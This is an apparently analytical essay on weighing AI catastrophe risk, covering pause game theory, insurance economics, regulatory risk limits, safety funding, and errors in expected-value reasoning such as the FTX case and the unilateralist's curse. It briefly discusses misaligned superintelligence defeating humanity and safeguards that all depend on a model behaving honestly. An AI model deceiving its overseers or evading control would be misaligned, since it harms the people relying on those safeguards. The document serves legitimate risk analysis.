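When catastrophe is very likely, someone who judges a large effort by its first step may badly underestimate it. If a programme divides the odds of catastrophe by ten four times in a row, a 99% risk falls to 91%, 50%, 9% and finally 1%. The first step removes only 8 percentage points, but it makes possible the next two, which remove about 41 points each. If the risk started at 1%, the whole programme could remove at most one point.

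The curve also describes research better than it describes a halt. A campaign with a 10% chance of permanently stopping anyone from building superintelligence reduces the risk by a tenth, whether that means 0.1 percentage points when the risk is 1% or 9 points when it is 90%. A high estimate therefore supports trying to stop development much more clearly than it supports another research project. If the halt is temporary, the gain also depends on what researchers achieve before it ends.

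A 50% estimate can be misleading too, because it may come from uncertainty about what kind of problem alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk. The average risk is 50%, but a unit of effort removes only about 0.1 percentage points in either case, rather than the 2.5 it would remove if the risk were actually 50%.

### When states might stop out of self-interest

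Critics of a moratorium often say that no state would stop while a rival continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a state might stop for selfish reasons.

In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control of its AI is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Uncontrolled superintelligence harms both states by *C*, measured against the value of a safe win. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

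Take two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with *W* at 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Its expected payoff is:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This falls below 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6. The formulas give these thresholds for other cases:

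| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, with *W* at 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 73% chance of winning an even race | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its weaker rival | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Between the two thresholds for equal rivals, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether each rival trusts the other to stop. A pause can make sense even if catastrophe isn't astronomically bad. At a *C* of 1.6, the expected loss from winning a race is 0.15 × 1.6 = 0.24, well below the prize of 1.

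The effect of a higher risk is less clear, because the model treats risk as the result of cutting corners, so a state that takes more risk also moves faster. If the risk is 50%, a mutual pause is stable under the formulas at any positive *C*, but a state would pause alone only if *C* was above about 73. If the risk is 50% because alignment is hard, and racing gives no more speed than before, that threshold falls to about 0.7. Believing that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it therefore helps a moratorium much more than believing that careless developers are dangerous.

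The model has the states choose only once and leaves out domestic politics, which Roussel and colleagues note may lead governments to act against their country's long-term interests. A "pause" in the model still ends with somebody building safe superintelligence, whereas under the MIRI treaty nobody might build it for decades. And if governments believed the 15% figure and thought extinction ten times as bad as winning is good, an equal rival should already have stopped, but none has.

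Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing polls, safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Choosing between 1% and 90%

People can reach very different estimates from the same evidence. In his review *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gives a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, then multiplies that by the chances that training fails to align them (30%), that better methods fail too (30%), that nobody shuts them down after a near miss (40%), and that they can defeat humanity (80%). If the two 30% figures and the 40% figure were each 90%, the result would be 52%. We can't yet determine by experiment which figures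 are right.

Even at 2.6%, he calls the situation dire and wants the world to do much more about it. But he objects to the idea that only a ban could help, because people who believe it might neglect alignment research. People convinced that doom is nearly certain may also take reckless measures.

A decision-maker who finds estimates of 1% and 90% equally credible could use their average, 45.5%. The lower estimate hardly affects the result, since replacing 1% with 0.01% gives 45.0%. The weight given to the 90% estimate matters more. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of being right, and the 1% estimate a 90% chance, gets an average of 9.9%, roughly the level at which Scher and colleagues would already halt development.

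The average estimate is not enough to choose a policy, because waiting may reveal which estimate is right. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a halt would cause a loss of 200 and remove nine tenths of the risk. Besides halting now or continuing, a third option is to prepare for a halt, at a loss of 5 units, and halt only if evidence shows that the risk is high. Assume that if the risk is 90%, this evidence has an 80% chance of arriving in time. An option's largest regret is the most by which it could turn out worse than the best choice.

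| Option | Loss if the risk is 1% | Loss if it is 90% | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 900 | 455 | 610 |
| Halt now | 201 | 290 | 246 | 191 |
| Prepare to halt | 15 | 417 | 216 | 127 |

Preparing is best on both measures, the average and the largest regret, but halting now would be best on both if the chance of stopping in time were below about 70%. Minimising the largest regret appeals to people who can't decide how much to trust each estimate. Its flaw is that it gives the same answer even if the 90% estimate has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The average takes that chance into account. With an 80% chance of stopping in time, it favours halting now only when the 90% estimate has at least a 59% chance of being right.

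Some supporters of a halt already recommend preparations. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that governments should build an "off-switch", the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict AI development if they later decide to. Harris describes a similar path to the treaty, in which the United States and China would first track chips, warn each other about large training runs and test ways of checking compliance. These steps require far less sacrifice than a halt, but the chance of stopping in time may shrink as governments wait. Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips will spread and that better algorithms will let people build dangerous systems with fewer of them, making a later halt much harder to enforce.

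## What people and governments already pay to avoid unlikely disasters

Most people already take precautions against dangers far less likely than a 10% chance of extinction, such as insuring their houses against fire and wearing seat belts. They would also refuse to board a plane that had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. People worried about AI use such examples to argue that ordinary prudence is enough to justify a large effort to reduce the risk. Each example resembles AI risk in some way, but also differs from it in a way that affects how much to spend.

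### Houses, cars and aircraft

People sensibly pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss. If a $400,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $400, yet many owners would pay a $600 premium because losing the house would hurt them more than a thousand times as much as losing $400. The same aversion to large losses could justify paying more than *d* × *L* to make an AI catastrophe less likely. But insurers can set premiums because they have records of thousands of fires, and they can pay claims because few of their customers' houses burn down at once. There are no records of AI catastrophes, and the worst would hit every customer at the same time.

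Drivers wear seat belts on every trip, though hardly any trip ends in a crash, and they don't feel foolish when they arrive safely. Similarly, a decade without an AI disaster wouldn't show that precautions had been a mistake. However, seat belts cost almost nothing, don't slow the car down, and have crash records to show how well they work. Publishing safety tests is fairly similar, but a long pause in AI development is more like giving up driving.

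The plane comparison is a good way to show that 10% is a large risk. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the safety target for aircraft systems is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. That is less than a one-in-a-million chance on a ten-hour flight, and a 10% chance is 100,000 times that limit. But, as with Bostrom's surgery comparison, the right choice depends on what happens to people who refuse, and someone fleeing a city under bombardment might board the same plane.

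### Insurance and self-protection

Insurance moves money to people who have suffered a loss. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker contrasted insurance with "self-protection", spending money to make a loss less likely. A burglar alarm is self-protection, and so is most of what people propose for reducing AI risk.

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that people who dislike risk more may not spend more on self-protection, which means making a loss less likely. Suppose someone has $200,000 and a 65% chance of losing half of it, and can lower that chance to 35% by spending $30,000. That reduces the expected loss by exactly $30,000, but if the loss happens anyway, they are left with $70,000 instead of $100,000. Someone who dislikes risk more may therefore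 choose not to spend the money.

| | Left if the loss happens | Left if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | $100,000 (65% chance) | $200,000 (35% chance) | $135,000 |
| Spend $30,000 | $70,000 (35% chance) | $170,000 (65% chance) | $135,000 |

Someone who cares only about the average outcome would be indifferent, but someone with log utility, for whom every doubling of wealth is worth the same, would refuse to spend the $30,000. Spending it would leave them with even less if the loss still happened.

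That reason for refusing doesn't apply if the loss is death, because the dead have no use for the $30,000. Suppose giving up 15% of your wealth would raise your chance of survival from 80% to 94%. If you valued survival in proportion to your wealth, you would be almost indifferent, since 0.94 × 85 is about the same as 0.80 × 100. If you were more risk-averse and valued it in proportion to the square root of your wealth, you would be about 8% better off paying. Risk aversion is therefore a reason to spend more on preventing extinction, but a less reliable reason to spend more on preventing a disaster with many survivors, who might wish their government had saved the money for food and rebuilding.

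Spending on insurance is also a poor guide to what people would spend on prevention. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, found that for most things money can't replace, such as good health or the life of a spouse, the amount of insurance people would buy at a fair price understates what lowering the risk is worth to them. Parents, for example, have no financial reason to insure the life of a young child who earns nothing, but they would pay a great deal to keep the child safe.

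The economist Richard Zeckhauser gives the example of a town without fire insurance that has one fire a year, which does $10,000 of damage. The town pays $12,000 a year to rent a fire engine that would prevent the damage. Paying the extra $2,000 is reasonable because a fire would ruin whoever it struck. If the residents could insure one another, the engine would be worth only $10,000. Nobody can insure the whole world against an AI catastrophe, so preventing one may also be worth more than the expected loss, though we can't tell from the example how much more.

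### The risks that regulators allow

Some industries have explicit limits on the risk of disaster. American rules require any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines this as a failure that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of that type.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how to put a number on this kind of standard. Faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the target was less than one. To meet that target, if a large aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could cause a fatal accident, the chance of each must be below one in a billion per flight hour.

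Nobody could derive a limit for AI this way, because the calculation starts from an accident record. Another aviation rule is easier to apply because it requires no estimate of probability. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance for aircraft makers, designers must assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely, and make sure the result isn't catastrophic. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its safeguards. The FAA also treats several failures as one if engineers can't show that they are independent. If all of a developer's safeguards rely on the same model behaving honestly, they would count as a single safeguard.

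The US Bureau of Reclamation considers both a dam's yearly probability of failure and the number of people who would die. A dam with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of failing and killing 10 people has the same expected deaths, 0.01 a year, as one with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing and killing 100. A limit on probability alone would ignore the number of deaths, which is most of what distinguishes an AI catastrophe from an ordinary accident.

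Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, scaled a British nuclear safety limit by the number of deaths to get a limit for human extinction. British guidelines on nuclear waste capped the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people at 1 in 100,000, and operators had to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. An accident of this kind might kill about five people, so Kent reasoned that the limit for killing everyone should be about a billion times lower than 1 in a million, or 1 in 10^15 a year. Counting future generations lowered it to 1 in 10^22.

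No published estimate of AI risk comes close to meeting these limits. The natural risk of a giant asteroid impact also exceeds them, and Kent acknowledges the objection that such strict limits could stop many other human activities. A milder approach limits each person's own risk, however many others share it. But a 10% chance that AI kills everyone this century is about 0.1% a year, 100 times the British cap. People can reasonably accept more risk from AI than from a waste site if they expect AI to cure their diseases, but they can't work out how much more from the guidelines.

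Kent was responding to physicists who had assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, might destroy the Earth. On some of their more cautious assumptions, the Moon's long survival showed only that the chance was below about 1 in 10,000. They wrote that this still left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the remark after Kent objected. They also had strong theoretical reasons to think the risk was zero.

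Another group put the chance below 1 in 50 million. Kent pointed out that this still allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He recommended agreeing on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. His advice is good for AI too, because the companies that want to release a model often decide how much risk is acceptable.

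### The limit before the Trinity test

The best-known numerical limit on the risk of ending the world dates from the Second World War. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later discussed this fear with the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about it in 1959.

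In Buck's account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told her that he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which doesn't match Buck's text. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all would be about 7,000 expected deaths.

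Probably no one made such a calculation. Kent found nothing in the project's technical analysis that could produce a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". Kent still considers the number good evidence of the risk Compton would have accepted, because Compton never corrected Buck. But Compton also told her it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity, which, taken literally, means accepting no risk at all.

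Even a genuine limit would reflect only what one official thought acceptable in wartime. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, felt they had to press ahead in case German scientists built a bomb first. If we applied the limit to AI, even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction would be more than 1,000 times the limit.

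The two cases also differ in how much theory could settle. In a 1946 report, three of the project's scientists showed that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, however hot it became. They allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work. Bethe later wrote that ignition was "simply impossible". Nobody has a theory of AI that could justify that much confidence about a superintelligent system.

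### Acting on one-in-a-million risks

Some people who work on AI risk argue that society routinely acts on risks of about one in a million, so a danger at least that likely shouldn't be dismissed as a Pascal's mugging. Jet engines, for example, fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still use planes that can land with one engine out, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. Passengers would be right to object if a pilot skipped one of these sessions, even though skipping it would almost certainly never cause a crash.

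The pilot's case is useful because it involves a small *reduction* in risk, which is what the mugging objection is about. Tiny risks also add up. Suppose crossing a road without looking has an 8-in-a-million chance of causing serious injury. Someone who did it once a day for 50 years would have about a 14% chance of being seriously hurt, so it would be foolish to ignore the danger just because each crossing is fairly safe.

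Airlines make millions of flights a year, however, so better training prevents crashes that would otherwise show up in the statistics. No one can check an estimate of extinction risk against such statistics. One response is to call an argument Pascal's mugging only if it relies on a tiny probability without solid evidence. Another is to lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and act on the lower figure. The second response seems better, because a 5% estimate reduced a thousandfold is still 50 in a million.

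Asteroid defence is a closer comparison to AI safety than aviation is, because a large enough impact would threaten everyone at once. Kent cites an estimate that the chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting the Earth is about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million a century. Governments still fund searches for asteroids.

### Spending on asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI

Most of NASA's asteroid-defence budget pays for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will cost $1.2 billion in total, according to The Space Review. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science funding by 47%, but still requested $304 million for asteroid defence, including $266 million for the telescope (NASA, *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*, 2025). Kiraly (2026) reports in *You just saved NASA's budget* that Congress gave the telescope $300 million.

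Most figures for AI safety funding cover donations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 11 funders, and its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The totals exclude spending by governments and by safety teams inside AI companies.

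*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up programmes. If governments still outspent donors in 2025, the two together spent more than $1.1 billion. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups, from which they expect a profit.

The table compares these sums with Shulman and Thornley's proposals for American government spending. The asteroid risk is the figure Kent cites, and the other risks are Toby Ord's estimates.

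| Purpose | Yearly amount | What it counts | Risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | $338 million (2026) | $300 million from Congress for the telescope, plus $38 million requested for other work | 1 in a million (10 km asteroid) |
| AI safety | $550 million (2025), $1.8 billion (2026, expected) | Donations from 11 funders | 10% |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $1 billion | Proposed, not spent | 10% |
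| Preventing pandemics | $30 billion | Proposed, not spent | 3% (engineered pandemics) |
| Reducing nuclear risk | Up to $1 billion | Proposed, not spent | 5% (full-scale nuclear war) |
| Building AI | About $300 billion (2025) | All AI investment, at about 1% of US GDP | |

Donors will spend about five times as much on AI safety in 2026 as NASA spends on asteroid defence. That would be proportional to the risks if AI had about a 1-in-190,000 chance of ending humanity this century. If the chance is 10%, as Ord estimates, AI safety receives about 19,000 times less money per unit of risk than asteroid defence. If spending by governments and companies made the true total ten times larger, AI safety would still receive about 1,900 times less.

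A gap that large suggests neglect, but there are other explanations. The one-in-a-million figure leaves out much of what the money buys, because the new telescope will look for asteroids as small as 140 metres across, which hit the Earth more often than giant ones but could not wipe out humanity. Astronomers also know how to find asteroids and predict their paths, and when they find that none of the largest is heading for us, the estimated risk falls without anyone having to move one. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI safety research lowers the risk from AI.

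The United States may also spend too much on asteroid defence. A 1-in-100-million yearly chance of an impact that kills 8 billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, about three of them American. Even if NASA's spending eliminated that risk, it would cost about $4 million for each life saved worldwide but $100 million for each American life saved, far above the official value of $14.2 million. The programme could still pass a cost-benefit test that counts only benefits to Americans, because it also protects against smaller asteroids. But if it failed that test, spending as much relative to the risk would be a poor goal for AI policy.

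NASA also plans for its spending on asteroid defence to fall to $81 million in 2028, once it has paid for most of the telescope, so comparing budgets from a single year can mislead. Expected donations to AI safety in 2026 exceed the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley proposed for the American government, but they are less than a fiftieth of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify. Whether AI safety looks neglected depends partly on which of these figures we use as the standard.

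People also often compare spending on AI safety with spending on building AI. In 2025, donors gave about $2 to AI safety for every $1,000 that investors and companies put into AI. A narrower measure of investment would give a higher ratio. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), for example, excludes publicly traded companies, internal research and capital spending, so it misses much of what the largest technology firms spend. A low ratio may mean only that chips cost more than safety researchers, but it does suggest that companies could afford more safety work if they knew of projects worth funding.

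We can't infer from these budgets what a government ought to spend. In 2019, pandemic budgets might have seemed about right compared with past spending, shortly before a pandemic that cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. That loss doesn't prove the budgets were too small, because a rare disaster can happen even when spending is sensible. To judge whether they were too small, we would have to know how far extra spending would have lowered the risk. The same is true of spending on AI risk.

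## What goes wrong when people act on crude expected-value sums

The crudest way to use expected value is to guess the probability that a plan will work, multiply it by a guess at how much good it would do, and choose the plan with the highest product, regardless of the methods it uses. When extinction is at stake, almost any plan that might help gets an enormous product, including plans that involve deceiving people or risking other people's lives.

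### Double or nothing

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies their expected wealth by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02.

| Rounds | Expected value (stake = 1) | Payoff after winning every round | Chance of having anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1,024 | 0.12% |
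| 100 | 7.24 | about 10^30 | less than 1 in 10^29 |

Playing another round always has a higher expected value than stopping. But someone who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually, so choosing the better bet at every step can produce a worthless plan. A gambler who can choose the stake can avoid this by betting only a small part of their money. At these odds, betting 2% of it each round makes the money grow fastest in the long run. After ten such rounds, the gambler would still have at least about 82% of their starting money, though the expected gain falls from 22% to 0.4%. Nobody can reduce the stake this way when losing means extinction.

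Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune, defended such bets in public. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a 51% chance of creating a second Earth against a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked if he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried questioned whether the second Earth would add value and how anyone could know the odds, but he accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, he replied that he might reach "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

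FTX collapsed ten months later. Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars in customer deposits, and his trading firm, Alameda Research, used some of the money for its own investments. A jury convicted him of fraud, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Finextra's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports.

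Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk was central to the sentencing. His lawyer said that he made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice. The prosecutor replied that this meant Bankman-Fried would do it again if the math seemed to justify it, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral". Judge Kaplan concluded that Bankman-Fried had weighed the cost of getting caught, discounted by how unlikely it was, against the gain from getting away with it, as quoted in Guzman's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years* (2024).

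The FTX case shows that a person who defends extreme bets in theory may also take reckless risks with other people's money. It is much weaker evidence that the theory caused the fraud, since many people commit fraud without any philosophy and most people who use expected value don't steal. One reader of *Personal reflections on FTX*, a 2024 post by the philosopher William MacAskill, argued that consequentialist reasoning, which judges acts only by their results, was part of the motive. But another said that nobody in effective altruism had encouraged Bankman-Fried to commit fraud.

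Even a favourable bet can be unfair to the people whose money is at stake. Suppose an exchange secretly puts a customer's $100 on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning. If it wins, it returns the $100 and keeps the $100 profit. The total expected value rises from $100 to $102, but the customer's share falls to $51. The bet would be wrong even if the exchange won. FTX's customers were likely to recover what their deposits were worth in dollars when the exchange went bankrupt, but Kaplan said that a thief who wins in Las Vegas with stolen money deserves no lighter sentence for repaying it.

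### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Someone who compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually get less than they expected, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With ten options the average is 1.54, and with a hundred it is about 2.5. The disappointment is smaller when one option really is much better than the others.

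Suppose a government compares ten AI safety programmes, each of which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.01 points, the best-looking programme will appear to lower the risk by about 0.025 points. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a reduction of that size would be worth about $164 billion, but the true reduction is worth $65 billion. If the programme cost $100 billion, it would appear worth funding even though its cost exceeded its benefit by $35 billion.

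If all ten estimates are equally unreliable, the government has still chosen as well as it could, and its only mistake is to expect too much. The curse leads to worse choices when doing nothing is an option, or when some estimates are less reliable than others. A wild guess about the value of preventing extinction can easily come out higher than a careful estimate for a malaria charity, because the guess can be too high by a larger amount.

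### When anyone can act alone

A second trap appears when several people could each take the same action. If ten actors independently consider a harmful act, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this can happen even if everyone wants only the common good, because the most optimistic person decides for all of them. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

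The calculation applies well to AI developers. If ten companies could each release a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to do so first. But the 40% figure assumes that their mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release would be closer to 5%.

The same problem can block good ideas. If a treaty needs ten countries to ratify it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing.

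### Side effects that reverse the answer

A safety project can cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one. A research project might lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points by making AI more reliable, but raise it by 0.4 points by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. If a calculation leaves out the second effect, the project will appear to reduce the risk, although it raises it by 0.1 points overall.

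Such omissions are often systematic. *Managing risks while trying to do good* points out that people gain status for trying to do good before anyone has seen all the consequences. Someone whose reputation depends on a project has little reason to look hard for ways it might backfire.

### Racing so that a careful developer leads

Some leading AI companies exist partly because of an argument about who should build AI first. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, calls its position a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, it argues, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to less careful ones.

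An example with invented numbers shows how much this argument depends on side effects. Suppose a careless developer's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's would have a 10% chance. If the careful developer joins the race and has a 30% chance of winning, the overall risk falls to:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

But another competitor may leave everyone less time for safety work. If that raises both developers' risks by a fifth, to 12% and 24%, the overall risk is 20.4%, slightly higher than if the careful developer had stayed out. Any proportional increase above about 18% cancels the benefit.

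The companies can reply that their rivals would have moved almost as fast without them, and that working on the most advanced systems lets them do better safety research and influence regulation. That could be enough to make joining worthwhile. But the people who start such companies are likely to be those most confident that they will be careful, so the unilateralist's curse gives them a reason to discount that confidence.

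In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off Britain's bomb project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His original decision may still have been reasonable given what he knew, but people can easily come to believe that a worse rival will develop a technology first, and that belief is hard to check.

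### Drastic action, exaggeration and concentrated power

A group convinced that everyone else will cause a catastrophe may decide to stop them by force. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that whoever first controlled a sufficiently powerful AI would need to use it for a "pivotal act" that prevented others from building a dangerous one. His example, which he did not offer as an actual plan, was destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He argued that without such an act, another group would soon build an AI that killed everyone. If he is right, even a very risky intervention could be worthwhile. But a group that wrongly trusts its own AI would reach the same conclusion, and its intervention might cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

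Crude expected-value sums can also tempt people to exaggerate. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later became a major funder of AI safety work, discussed this two months before FTX collapsed. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, he asks whether utilitarianism recommends honesty or saying "whatever it takes" to win people over, and finds that utilitarians disagree. Suppose overstating the risk from AI would raise a law's chance of passing from 30% to 40%, but there is a one-in-four chance that opponents would expose the exaggeration and defeat the law. The law's chance of passing is then 0.75 × 40% = 30%, so the campaigners gain nothing, and people may not believe their next warning. AI companies are similarly tempted to understate the risk.

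Putting one organisation in charge of AI might reduce accidents, but it would also give that organisation enormous power. Suppose it lowered the risk of an existential accident from 10% to 6%, but created a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship in the cases where no accident happened. If the dictatorship ruined humanity's long-term prospects as an accident would, the total risk would be 6% + 0.94 × 5% = 10.7%, higher than the original 10%.

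In a 2017 email that later became public in a lawsuit, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told their fellow co-founder Elon Musk that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under the head of Google's DeepMind. They therefore objected to a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final system, but even if he meant it, a safe structure would have to work if he changed his mind.

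### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky proposed correcting for unreliable estimates by combining each one with a prior, meaning what we would have expected before seeing it. His example is a website that rates beers out of five and adds ten imaginary reviews with the average score of 3.66 to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets 3.97, while one with a hundred gets 4.88.

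For estimates of how much good an action does, Karnofsky uses a similar formula. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate *X* has an error with standard deviation *e*, then:

adjusted estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *X*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

A rougher estimate counts for less. If *m* is 0, *s* is 1, and the error is as large as the estimate itself, the formula becomes *X*/(*X*² + 1). An estimate of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001, so a mugger who promises more becomes less persuasive.

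That result depends on the shape of the prior. Toby Ord replied in the comments that a normal distribution is wrong for cases like Pascal's mugging. A fat-tailed prior would assign more probability to an action being extraordinarily valuable, so a very high estimate would shrink less.

The prior's width matters too. Another commenter, David Barry, considered an estimate that a type of health charity could save a life for $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. A typical charity would need about $4,500 to save a life if charities' cost-effectiveness varied by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if it varied by a factor of ten.

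Choosing a prior for AI safety is harder still. We could compare a proposal with other government research programmes, past attempts to control dangerous technologies, or past predictions of the end of the world, and each would suggest shrinking the estimate by a different amount. For this reason Karnofsky relies partly on intuition, though he admits it can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He also advises trusting a conclusion more when several unrelated arguments support it, which is easier to do.

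### Rules, consent and moral uncertainty

A side constraint is a rule, such as a ban on stealing, that applies even when breaking it seems to have a higher expected value. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill rejected the idea that the ends justify the means and said that people who think they are exceptions to ordinary moral rules are deceiving themselves (*A personal statement on FTX*, 2022).

People who care only about consequences can have a reason to follow such rules too. Suppose 1,000 people each consider breaking a rule, and breaking it would do good in only 10 cases. If they recognise 90% of those cases but also wrongly approve 5% of the rest, 9 people will break the rule for good reason and about 50 by mistake. Someone who decides to break it therefore has only about a 15% chance of being right. If everyone follows the rule, the 50 mistakes are avoided, but the 9 also hold back. Allowing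 exceptions for emergencies would help the 9, but people who expect AI to kill everyone soon will think they are already in an emergency.

Consent and outside review deal more directly with the unilateralist's curse. If the ten actors in the earlier example decided by majority vote, and their errors were independent, the chance of wrongly approving the act would fall from 40% to about 3 in a million. Where a vote isn't possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should require a higher estimate before acting, and that this threshold should increase with the number of others who could act.

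A vote among the companies able to build advanced AI would leave out everyone who decided not to build it because of the danger. It would also leave out everyone else who would bear the risk, which was Häggström's concern about consent. Review also takes time, and a majority can be wrong. For example, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, but most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually helped humanity. But successes may be easier to remember than failures, and the results of leaking a document are poor evidence about an act that could kill everyone.

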